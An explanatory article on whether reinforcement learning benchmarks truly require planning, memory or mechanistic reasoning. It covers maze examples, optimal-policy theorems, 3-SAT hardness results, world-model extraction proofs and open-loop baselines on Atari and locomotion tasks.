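# When reinforcement learning benchmarks require planning, memory or mechanistic reasoning

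## What planning, memory and mechanistic reasoning mean in a reinforcement learning task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, moves a simulated robot or finds its way through a maze. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks scored in the same way. A benchmark often comes with a claim about which ability a good score reflects. For example, board games and box-pushing puzzles are used to test planning, and mazes with vanishing cues are used to test memory.

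A high score alone doesn't show which abilities an agent used, because a score measures only how much reward the agent collected. An agent that works out where each move leads can earn the same score as one that repeats moves that happened to work in training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often assume planning is necessary for careful reasoning and for coping with new situations. Whether that assumption holds depends on the task and on what "planning" and "necessary" mean.

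### States, observations and returns

A reinforcement learning task runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment responds with a reward r_t, which is a number, and a new state. In a maze with no moving parts the state is simply the agent's position. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s_t, a_t), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return:

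r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and the return then covers one episode.

A state is Markov if the next state and reward depend only on that state and the current action. It must therefore include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a door opens only after the agent has stepped on a certain tile, the state must include whether the agent has done so as well as its current position.

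Agents often can't observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observation o_t. A task is partially observable when the current observation leaves out something that matters for the choice of action. The full record of earlier observations and actions makes up for the missing information because that record is itself Markov, as *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) explains. Because the record grows with every step, practical agents compress it with what Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a memory function in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. A common choice is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal summary from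 one step to the next.

Partially observable tasks differ widely in how much of the observation history the agent needs. Wang and colleagues separate weak POMDPs, where a few recent observations are enough for near-optimal play, from strong ones, where the agent needs long-term memory. They count Atari video games among the weak ones. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but a few consecutive frames do, so a benchmark can be formally partially observable and need hardly any memory.

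### Policies, planning and models

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. An open-loop policy follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the agent observes. A reactive policy maps the current observation to an action, without memory or search. A memory-based policy also uses earlier observations and actions.

A reactive policy uses only the present state to choose an action, but it can still account for long-term consequences. Training can assign each state and action a value, the return to expect from taking that action there and acting well from then on. Once those values are right, the agent can pick the action with the highest value without predicting anything, because the values already include the long-term consequences. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives model-free reinforcement learning, which learns in this way from experienced reward, as a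 prime example of adaptive behaviour in a reactive system without any explicit internal model.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing the consequences of several possible courses of action. Published definitions differ slightly. Hamrick and colleagues define it as using a learned or given model of the world to construct imagined trajectories or plans. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the ability to choose actions based on predictions of events not yet experienced. Both definitions imply comparison without stating it, since a prediction helps with a choice only if it can be compared with another.

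Planning can take place when an agent acts or only during training. Planning when the agent acts is called decision-time search. Hamrick and colleagues give model-predictive control as the classic case, in which the agent uses its model to optimise a sequence of actions from the current state. They contrast this with Dyna, an older method that plans during training, using a model to simulate experience and training a policy on the simulated data. The resulting policy may be an ordinary reactive one, so a benchmark result may show that planning helped to train an agent without showing that the agent plans when it acts.

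A world model is information in an agent that can be used to predict how the agent's actions will affect its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of predictive model from a representation of states alone. For example, a network that plays a board game may encode where the pieces are without encoding what a move would do to them. An agent can also have a world model without using it to plan. The paper's proof aims to show that an agent has learned the true dynamics of its environment up to some error, but does not establish what model, if any, the agent uses when it acts.

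Mechanistic reasoning has no settled definition in this literature. A workable definition is inferring how parts of an environment produce their effects, and using this to predict cases not met in training. The closest established field is causal reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a growing understanding that robust decisions rely on some knowledge of the environment's causal mechanisms, but this does not provide a test for mechanistic reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability is a separate field that studies what happens inside trained networks. An agent can have a world model without reasoning mechanistically. For example, a list of every transition the agent has experienced is a world model for those cases, but it cannot predict the effect of a lever the agent has never pulled.

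### One maze in four versions

A small change to a maze can make a different ability useful. In one maze, a corridor runs ten steps east from the start to a junction, where one-cell arms lead north and south. The reward is in the north arm. The agent can step in any of the four compass directions and observes its own position.

In the *plain maze* the agent always starts at the western end and every move works. It can collect the reward in every episode by following the list "east ten times, then north", without observing anything. A planner would make the same eleven moves and earn the same score, so a perfect score is evidence only that the agent made eleven correct moves.

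In the *random-start maze*, the agent begins in any of the ten corridor cells. A reactive policy, in the form of a table with one action per position, is now sufficient. The fixed list of actions "east ten times, then north" also reaches the reward from every cell, because the wall at the junction stops an agent that keeps trying to move east. The list takes eleven steps, while the table takes 6.5 on average. If the benchmark counts only successes, the two score the same. The benefit of using observations appears in the score only if the benchmark penalizes extra steps.

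In the *cue maze*, the reward lies north or south at random, and only a sign at the start shows which. This is the T-maze, a standard memory test since 2001, when Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* used it to study how long a network can retain a cue. The correct turn gave a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of −0.1, and either ended the episode. A reactive policy receives the same observation at the junction whatever the sign showed, so it turns the correct way half the time. Without discounting, its expected return is at most 1.95, against 4 for a policy that remembers the sign, which takes one bit of memory. An open-loop policy also gets 1.95, so observations give no advantage in this maze without memory.

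The argument that this task needs internal memory depends on the corridor being one lane wide. If the corridor had two lanes and the agent could still observe its position, a reactive policy could take the northern lane when the sign points north and the southern lane when it points south, stay in that lane, and turn at the junction towards the side it is on. This policy would succeed every time without internal memory, because the agent's position stores the cue.

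In the *changing maze*, each episode has a new layout, or a familiar one with a door that has moved or shut. If the agent receives a map, it can compare routes before setting out. Without a map, it must explore and remember what it found before it can plan. Ritter and colleagues built a small task of this second type, the Memory&Planning Game. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid of symbols and sees only the symbol it stands on and the symbol it has to reach. Each episode uses new symbols, which stay in place until it ends. The agent gets a new goal each time it reaches one, and has 100 steps to reach as many as possible.

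Earlier agents with memory did no better on this game than a strategy that explores perfectly within each task but forgets the grid when the task ends. They had stored the layout, which planning routes requires, but could not work out routes from it. An agent with a new component that repeatedly processes its stored transitions took close to the shortest paths after only a few goals. The same contrast appeared in street-level navigation through city neighbourhoods the agents had never visited. The new agent reached 28.7 goals per episode, compared with at most 14.5 for earlier agents that could look up stored steps from the current episode and 10.0 for a plain recurrent network.

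Testing an agent on new maze layouts does not guarantee that it needs planning, memory or mechanistic reasoning. If the reward is always in the north-east corner and there are few walls, a policy of heading north-east and sliding along obstacles will do well on unseen layouts. To require mechanistic reasoning, the task needs an additional element, such as levers and doors whose connections the agent has to work out. Even then, if every lever opens the door of the same colour, an agent may succeed on new colours by matching them, without understanding what a lever does.

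### Fixed and stationary environments

The plain maze and the random-start maze are fixed environments, meaning that the map, the rules and the goal are the same in every episode. The cue maze and the changing maze are stationary but not fixed, because each episode's goal or layout is drawn from a distribution that does not change over time. Most benchmarks that use procedural generation, in which a program produces new levels, are also stationary but not fixed.

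People often confuse these two properties, but they have different consequences. In a stationary environment, training can in principle fit a policy to the whole distribution of episodes, and the policy can then handle new ones without further learning. The Memory&Planning Game is stationary even though its goal changes many times within an episode. The cue maze would become non-stationary if, after a million episodes, its sign started pointing to the wrong arm and kept doing so. A previously optimal policy would then fail every time, and the agent would recover only by learning again or by inferring that the rule had flipped. Whether an environment counts as stationary does depend on the time span considered. If the sign had flipped regularly throughout training, its current meaning would be another hidden part of the state, and a memory-based policy could learn to track it.

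### Three senses of "require"

Someone who writes that a benchmark requires planning, or memory, may mean any of three things.

The strictest sense of "require" is necessity in principle, which means that no policy without the ability can score well. Memory in the one-lane cue maze meets this standard, as the 1.95 ceiling proves. Planning almost never can. In a task with finitely many possible histories, a table that lists a planner's action after each history acts exactly as the planner does, but predicts nothing. If the agent observes the full state, the table only needs to list an action for each state, because every finite MDP has an optimal reactive policy. Anyone who claims that a benchmark requires planning must therefore mean something weaker.

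Saying that a task requires planning usually means that no policy of practical size can solve it without planning. A table listing the right action for every situation would also solve it, but nobody could store the table or gather the experience to fill it. A maze with 20 doors, each open or shut, has about a million layouts, and one with 40 doors has about a trillion. The table needs an action for every cell in each layout, so a policy that fits in a computer has to work out the action from the layout instead. This is a sensible definition, but it is hard to show that a task meets it, because one has to rule out every compact shortcut, such as always heading north-east, as well as the table. Large neural networks make this harder still, since a network may take in an observation and put out an action like any reactive policy while its layers carry out something close to a search.

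The weakest sense is necessity in training, where the usual training methods do not find policies without the ability, even though such policies may exist and be small enough. Bakker's experiments show how much this sense can differ from the other two. Bakker trained three systems on the cue maze with corridors of 5 to 70 steps, ten runs for each length. The first used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to preserve information over long gaps. The second used a simpler recurrent network, and the third used a table with one memory bit that the agent could switch on and off. The task needs only one bit of memory, so each system could in principle hold the cue. The LSTM agent succeeded in every run up to a corridor length of 50, while the other two coped only with much shorter corridors. The simpler systems lacked a workable way to learn, from a reward at the junction,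 that a sign many steps earlier had mattered, so their failures do not show what the maze requires in principle or how large a sufficient policy must be.

Bakker found the same thing in a harder task, in which the agent had to balance a pole on a cart whose left and right controls were swapped in half the episodes. The agent could see which mode applied for the first second of each episode, but not afterwards. In ten runs the simpler recurrent network never learned to balance the pole beyond that second. The LSTM agent learned to balance it indefinitely in two runs, and for hundreds or thousands of steps in the other eight.

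Most experimental evidence about benchmarks concerns necessity in training. A memory gap, for example, is the difference in return between a memory-based and a reactive policy trained under matched conditions. It reflects the results of two training runs, and a better training method could shrink or widen it. As Dyna illustrates, an agent may also need a planner to learn a good policy within a reasonable amount of experience, but not need one afterwards.

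## What can be proved about fixed and varied environments

Giving an agent a new level in every episode stops it from succeeding by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, but does not force it to plan. A classical theorem implies that some reactive policy does as well as any planner, as long as the agent can see which level it is in. Variety does affect how large that policy has to be, and a policy that can pursue many different goals must contain a good deal of information about its environment. Both effects have proofs, but the proofs allow simpler policies than one might expect.

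### Why a reactive policy is enough in principle

In any finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, at least one deterministic reactive policy earns the highest possible expected return from every state. Policies that use memory, search or randomisation cannot do better.

The proof uses a table of guesses V(s) at the best return obtainable from each state s. One round of updating replaces every guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future return:

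V(s) ← max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

If two such tables differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one round, because the formula multiplies the old guesses by γ. Over many rounds the difference shrinks towards zero, so the process converges to the same table, V*, whatever table it starts from. The reactive policy that takes the maximising action in each state earns V*.

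A more elaborate policy can't achieve a higher total than V*. Suppose an agent follows any policy for k steps and then collects V* for the state it has reached. Its total is at most V* for the starting state, because the formula for V* already uses the best action at each step. Anything the agent could gain by continuing with its own policy after step k, instead of collecting V*, shrinks in proportion to γ^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

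Memory doesn't help here because the state is Markov. When episodes have a time limit, the state must include the time left to be Markov. For example, an agent may be two steps from a small reward and ten steps from a large one. It should go for the large reward if it has ten steps left, but take the small one if it has only five. A reactive policy can choose correctly in both cases only if it observes the time left.

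If the start never varies and nothing in the environment is random, as in the plain maze, the agent doesn't even need to observe anything. The optimal reactive policy passes through the same states in every episode, so a fixed list of its actions is an open-loop policy with the same return. A benchmark of this kind can't require planning or memory of past observations in the strict sense, however long or intricate its levels are.

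### Many levels make one larger task

Suppose a benchmark has N levels, each a finite MDP with its own layout and rules. They combine into one MDP whose states are pairs (i, s), where i is the level and s is the state within it. The level is drawn at the start of the episode and stays the same until the end, so the transition function is simply

P((i, s′) | (i, s), a) = P_i(s′ | s, a)

This larger task is still a finite MDP, so it also has an optimal reactive policy. This holds even if walls move during an episode, since s can include their positions.

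The argument holds only if the agent can see the level. An agent that sees the whole map at every step needs neither memory nor planning in the strict sense. If it sees only its own position, it can't distinguish two levels that require different actions at that position, so it may need memory, as in the cue maze.

A label can also show the agent which level it is in. An agent that sees "level 37" and no map can look up the right actions if it has trained on level 37. On an unseen level, the label helps neither a lookup table nor a planner. A test on unseen levels therefore distinguishes planners from lookup tables only if the agent receives information from which it could work out a route.

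The theorem does not show how to find the optimal policy. It covers both the training levels and the test levels, but training gives the agent no direct information about the test levels. Many policies are optimal on the training levels, and most of them may do badly on other levels. Experiments that vary the number of training levels are needed to determine which of these policies training produces.

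### How large the policy becomes

A policy in the form of a table needs one entry for every situation. Take a maze on a ten-by-ten grid in which ten cells hold wall blocks, leaving 90 free cells. The number of entries depends on what can vary:

| What varies | Table entries |
|---|---|
| The agent's position | 89 |
| The agent's position and the goal | 8,010 |
| The position, the goal and the places of the ten blocks | about 1.4 × 10^17 |
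| The same, with twenty blocks | about 3.4 × 10^24 |

Allowing the goal to move makes the table 90 times larger, which is still manageable, but allowing the walls to move makes it impractical. With ten blocks, the table would take up about 35 million gigabytes at two bits per entry, which is enough to specify one of four directions.

In the planning literature, a universal plan is a policy that fixes a response to every possible situation in advance. The obvious objection to universal plans is their size, and a counting argument seems to show that no encoding can help. With four actions and M situations, there are 4^M possible policies, and a description of L bits can specify at most 2^L of them. Most policies therefore need about 2M bits, as many as a table listing the action for each situation.

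The argument is correct for policies picked at random, but the optimal policy for a maze follows from a few short rules about walls and movement. A short program can compute it by searching outwards from the goal one cell at a time until it reaches the agent, visiting each of the 90 free cells at most once. The optimal policy for any task with short rules also has a short description, which consists of the rules and a general solving program.

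Such a program compares routes, so it is effectively a planner. The compact alternative to the table may therefore be planning, but the counting argument can't establish that, because some other short policy, perhaps a few rules about corners and dead ends, might do as well or nearly as well. To rule that out, a proof has to show that the right action is hard to compute, in addition to showing that a table of the right actions would be large.

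### Short rules with hard decisions

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) construct tasks for which such a proof exists. They compare how much computation it takes to work out a task's rules with how much it takes to work out the best action. Their main example uses 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem that asks whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause is three terms joined by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation.

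The state of their 3-SAT MDP contains a formula with n variables and n clauses, a current setting of the variables, and a step counter. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. On the first step, it chooses 0 to give up and receive a reward of 0.5 at the end of the episode, or 1 to attempt the formula. If it makes the attempt, it then sets the variables one at a time to 0 (false) or 1 (true), and receives a reward of 1 if the final setting makes the formula true and 0 otherwise.

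Take a formula with three variables:

(u₁ or u₁ or u₂) and (not u₁ or not u₁ or u₃) and (not u₁ or not u₁ or not u₃)

If u₁ is true, the second clause holds only if u₃ is true, and the third only if u₃ is false. So u₁ must be false, and u₂ must be true to satisfy the first clause. The agent should therefore attempt the puzzle, setting u₁ to 0, u₂ to 1 and u₃ to either value. If the u₂ in the first clause is replaced with u₁, that clause holds only if u₁ is true, which the other two clauses still rule out. The puzzle then has no solution, so changing one of its nine terms has changed the agent's best first action from attempting the puzzle to giving up.

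Each action in the game changes one variable and advances the counter, and the reward depends on whether every clause contains a true term. Feng and Zhong prove that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute both the game's transitions and its reward with a depth that doesn't grow with n and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. Such circuits form the class AC⁰.

The first action, by contrast, should be 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so anything that always gets it right also solves 3-SAT. That makes the optimal policy NP-complete to compute. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds the answer for every formula in time polynomial in its length, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Under a related conjecture, Feng and Zhong prove that no plain feedforward network with a constant number of layers, polynomial width and limited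 numerical precision can represent the optimal policy as n grows, and they extend the result to transformers.

Feng and Zhong also describe two earlier results of this kind, which compared models with value functions but didn't consider policies. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2020) built tasks whose rules need a constant number of straight-line pieces while the optimal value function needs exponentially many. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) used circuits instead, and found value functions that constant-depth AND, OR and NOT circuits of polynomial size can't compute. Feng and Zhong point out that a neural network with a constant number of layers can still represent those value functions, so the 3-SAT result is considerably stronger.

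A planner that knows the rules perfectly still has to solve the 3-SAT formula, which is the hard part, so the result is not a victory for planning. The theorem compares how hard it is to represent the rules with how hard it is to represent the best action, but it doesn't cover how hard it is to compute the best action from the rules. Feng and Zhong treat that step as a separate source of error. The planner's advantage over a fixed-depth network is that it can keep trying settings of the variables for as long as necessary, which for 50 variables might mean trying about 10^15 of them.

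If the conjectures hold, the 3-SAT MDP requires a lot of computation per decision, but that computation needn't be planning in the sense of comparing courses of action. Search is one way to do it, but the three-variable formula above was solved by working out which clauses conflict, without simulating an episode.

A second family of tasks from the same paper shows that an agent can act optimally without being able to predict how well it will do. The agent receives a logic circuit, evaluates its gates one by one, and earns a reward if the final output is 1. A constant-depth circuit is enough to choose the next gate. But the value of the starting position depends on the output of the whole given circuit, which no constant-depth circuit can compute if a standard conjecture holds.

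### What hardness proofs leave open about benchmarks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Even if no fast method works on all formulas, the ones a benchmark's generator produces may be easy. Suppose the generator puts at least one un-negated variable in every clause. Setting every variable to true then solves every level, so the open-loop policy "always play 1" gets a perfect score. This is true however large and varied the levels are, even though the rules are still those of the 3-SAT MDP.

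The proof also concerns perfect play, while most benchmarks also give credit for imperfect play. A policy that always gives up earns 0.5 on every formula. If half the formulas have a solution, the best possible average is 0.75, so this policy gets two thirds of the best possible score while ignoring the formula. To make the score reflect the hard decision, a benchmark designer would have to lower the reward for giving up or report scores relative to this baseline.

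The rules of an environment are not always simpler than its optimal policy. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that the order reverses in a task with complicated transitions and no rewards, where any policy is optimal, and they regard such cases as possibly pathological. The reversal seems less unusual in benchmarks. A game may simulate water, crowds and collapsing buildings while the player wins by holding down the right arrow key, which makes its rules far harder to learn than a winning policy.

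They also tested their ordering outside the constructed tasks, on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Humanoid, InvertedPendulum and Ant. They trained an agent on each robot with TD3, a standard model-free method, and recorded its behaviour. Then they trained small networks of several sizes to reproduce the robot's dynamics, the rewards, the agent's policy and its value function. In every setting, the value function was the hardest to reproduce and the policy was second hardest, while the dynamics and rewards were the easiest.

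This supports the ordering for these robots, though it uses the agent's learned policy in place of the optimal one. It isn't evidence that controlling them requires planning, because the behaviour came from a reactive policy trained with TD3. A policy can be harder to represent than the rules and still fit easily into an ordinary network.

### Reading a model out of a policy

In addition to the hardness proofs about a policy's size and computation, there are theorems about the information it contains. *General agents contain world models* proves that the policy of any agent that handles a wide enough range of goals must encode information about the environment's transition probabilities, however the agent was trained.

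The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the lever, pull it, and see the door open next", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have.

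Under these assumptions, an outside observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The observer only needs to query the policy, and the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 gives an estimate of the probability that is accurate to within about 0.075. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,001 gives a similar accuracy, about 0.071. Longer goals make up for poor performance because even a weak agent needs some information about the transition to keep any fixed fraction of the best success rate over a thousand subgoals.

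The method of extraction is ingenious and quite simple. Imagine a lever that opens a door with some unknown probability, after which the door shuts and the agent can return to the lever. The observer offers the agent a choice of two goals:

- press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times
- press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times

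The agent has no control over how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The observer raises k from 0 to 10 and records the k at which the agent switches from blue to red. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings in ten tries is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 7, and the observer estimates the door's probability of opening as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose wrongly when the odds are close, but it still has to switch at 6, 7 or 8.

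The observer needs to see only the agent's first action and never has to watch it pull the lever. For one transition, the proof only has to assume that the agent is competent at about n goals of this form.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the goal must be met right after the first action, an optimal agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it, not how likely it is to succeed. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't use the agent's choices to rule out any probability between 0 and 1.

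Most reinforcement learning benchmarks fall outside the theorem simply because they have one goal. A policy for reaching the north arm of a fixed maze doesn't have to handle goals that involve levers or any other part of the maze. To apply the theorem to a benchmark result, one would have to show that the agent does well on many multi-step goals in the same environment.

### A model that nobody consults

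The theorem can apply to an agent that does not plan. In the lever example, the relevant part of the policy is a list with one entry for each value of k. The entry is "blue" for 0 to 6 and "red" for 7 to 10. A programmer who knew the door's behaviour could write this list and give it to an agent that only looks up entries. An observer could still recover the figure of 0.7 from where the colour changes, so the list contains a world model even though the agent never uses it to predict anything.

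The theorem in *General agents contain world models* still allows model-free training, even though the paper's broader conclusion is that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. If such training succeeds across enough goals, the resulting policy will contain a world model that no one built in.

The paper's experiments test the extraction method but can't settle whether this happens in practice. Each agent had an explicit model and planned with it, so there was certain to be a model to recover. The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 100, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the agents with the least training to 0.032 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's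 main assumption.

Recovering a table of transition probabilities also doesn't show that an agent reasons about mechanisms. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp and opens a door in the same step. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp's circuit drives the door or the door's circuit drives the lamp. An agent can reach any goal under the existing rules without knowing which, but it needs to know to predict whether the door will still open after someone removes the bulb. *General agents contain world models* contrasts its result with an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that agents must have learned a causal model if they adapt to a large enough range of changes in the environment. Agents therefore need less knowledge to reach new goals under fixed rules than to adapt when the rules change.

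### Hidden states and random choices

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the extraction still works if the failure rate is below one half, though the bound on the error is looser. The limit is one half because the extraction uses two-way choices. An agent that tosses a coin between red and blue picks the better goal half the time, which already gives it at least half the best success rate, but its choices contain no information about the door.

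Another theorem in the same paper, for deterministic agents, needs far simpler goals than the original. The ten-pull choice covers 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, while Cifuentes offers the agent only two at a time, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal deterministic agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success (0.30), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices alone place the probability that the door opens between 0.276 and 0.318.

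The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is surprising because the agent would seem to have nothing to learn a model from. It holds because the theorem's goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so an agent may achieve a goal without ever finding out. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever as often as it needs to, which makes random movement an optimal way to pursue either goal. The agent needs knowledge of the environment only for its first choice between the two goals.

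A benchmark built from these goals would have hidden states and very long tasks, but an optimal agent could ignore every observation after its first move. It would need to know the probabilities but not remember what it had seen. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations needn't know the underlying world at all. Real memory benchmarks usually have time limits and reward the agent for things it can detect, so the theorem has little direct bearing on them.

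### Whether variety favours learned search

None of these proofs shows that training on varied levels will produce an agent that searches. The best-known argument that it might is an informal one in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, its term for a learned program that itself runs an optimisation process such as search.

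They start from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of selection, which they measure in bits. One bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the agent's habits, or the agent can do it when it acts by searching for a good action. Suppose there are N kinds of level, each needing a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits in total. Producing an agent that can do x bits of selection on each level costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over the N kinds of level, so each level receives

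(P − f(x)) / N + x

The agent can apply its whole search to whichever level it is on, so the search term x isn't divided by N. Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and learning a search procedure that adds 10 bits on every level uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of level, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives 90. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits and tuning plus search gives 18. The two approaches give the same amount at 20 kinds.

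Branching adds to the pressure to plan. In chess or Go, almost every game soon reaches a position no one has seen before, and habits learned from earlier positions may not work there. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best programs for these games at the time used a hand-written tree search. They suspect that a network without one would have to learn something similar to play chess well.

They also suggest that search might appear without any variety, because training methods tend to favour simple programs. Listing every turn in one very long maze may take more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. A strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce a maze solver from training on a single maze, even though that maze strictly requires only a fixed list of moves. Training on a task can thus produce either more or less than the task requires.

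Hubinger and colleagues themselves make some of the arguments for heuristics. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A table that learns each answer separately will never search, however varied its training. Pressure to act quickly favours heuristics worked out in advance, and gradual training may never produce a search procedure if it is useless until most of its parts are in place.

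The argument's weakest assumption is that each kind of level needs a completely different policy. The paper calls this a toy model, and the assumption is false for many benchmarks. For example, if the reward is always in the north-east corner, one policy can do well on ten thousand sparse layouts. Training on one layout then helps on all the others, so N is close to 1 rather than 10,000. The argument for search applies only when levels differ in what the agent has to do, and the number of levels doesn't show how often they do.

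## How far simple policies get on standard benchmarks

The proofs don't settle whether the benchmarks researchers use require planning or memory. One way to find out is to score a policy that lacks one of these abilities. If the policy does well, the benchmark doesn't require that ability in any of the three senses, because the policy exists, fits in a computer, and was found by a workable search or training method.

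A bad score is much weaker evidence. The task may need the missing ability, or the search may have missed a good policy of the same simple kind.

### Memorised button presses in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. In its original version, each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results. An optimal open-loop policy therefore exists for every game, though finding even a good one may be hard. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that searches only for open-loop policies.

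The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has met, where a history is the sequence of actions and observations since the start of the episode. After each episode, it works backwards from the last step and updates the value of every action it took:

q(h, a) ← r + max_b q(h′, b)

Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, and h′ is the resulting history. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q is the best total the Brute has achieved so far from that point. If "left, left" earned 10 points and "left, right" earned 30, the value of opening with "left" is 30, and no later failure can lower it. In the next episode the Brute follows the best sequence it has found, but occasionally takes a random action that may lead to a better one.

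In a deterministic game, the actions determine the observations, so the best path through the tree is a fixed list of button presses. The Brute compares courses of action while it builds the tree, so it plans during training, as Dyna does. Its scores are therefore evidence about whether an agent needs observations to play the game, but they don't show whether finding a good sequence of actions requires planning.

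Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each. They compared it with DQN, a well-known method that trains a neural network to estimate action values from the screen. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, a change that makes the game ignore the agent's new action with probability 0.25 at each step and repeat the previous one. These are the average scores over the last 100 episodes of training:

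| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. So on many of the original Atari games, an agent could match the state of the art without reacting to anything on the screen.

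On Freeway, the Brute scored 1.1 and DQN scored 32.2. A fixed list of button presses that scores 32 certainly exists, because anyone could record DQN's presses in a good episode and play them back. The Brute's low score therefore shows only that it didn't find such a list.

Sticky actions disrupt memorised sequences because timing errors build up. Each change of action has a 75% chance of happening on time, so a sequence with ten changes runs exactly as intended about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN lost little or nothing. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions distinguish brittle memorisation from policies that respond to the game.

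That seems right for the Brute, but other open-loop policies could score higher than it does with sticky actions. The random repeats split the Brute's tree into more and more branches, so it rarely returns to a history it has already seen and learns very little. Sticky actions don't affect an open-loop policy that holds down one button for the whole game, because they only repeat the button it was already pressing.

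Other researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by varying only the start of the game, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute still do well. An agent only has to recognise which start it was given and play the matching list of actions. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. Machado and colleagues therefore built sticky actions into a new version of the ALE and recommended them for both training and testing. The Brute's high scores apply to the old deterministic version.

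### Robots that move to a fixed rhythm

Walking seems to need observations more than Atari games do, since a robot that ignores its own body ought to fall over. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. In their policy, the target position of each joint i follows a wave:

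q_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Each joint can have its own amplitude a_i, phase shift φ_i and offset b_i. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. A general-purpose optimiser tunes these parameters using only the total return of each episode. A policy has about a dozen parameters, compared with thousands in a typical neural network, and a computer can calculate every target position before the robot moves.

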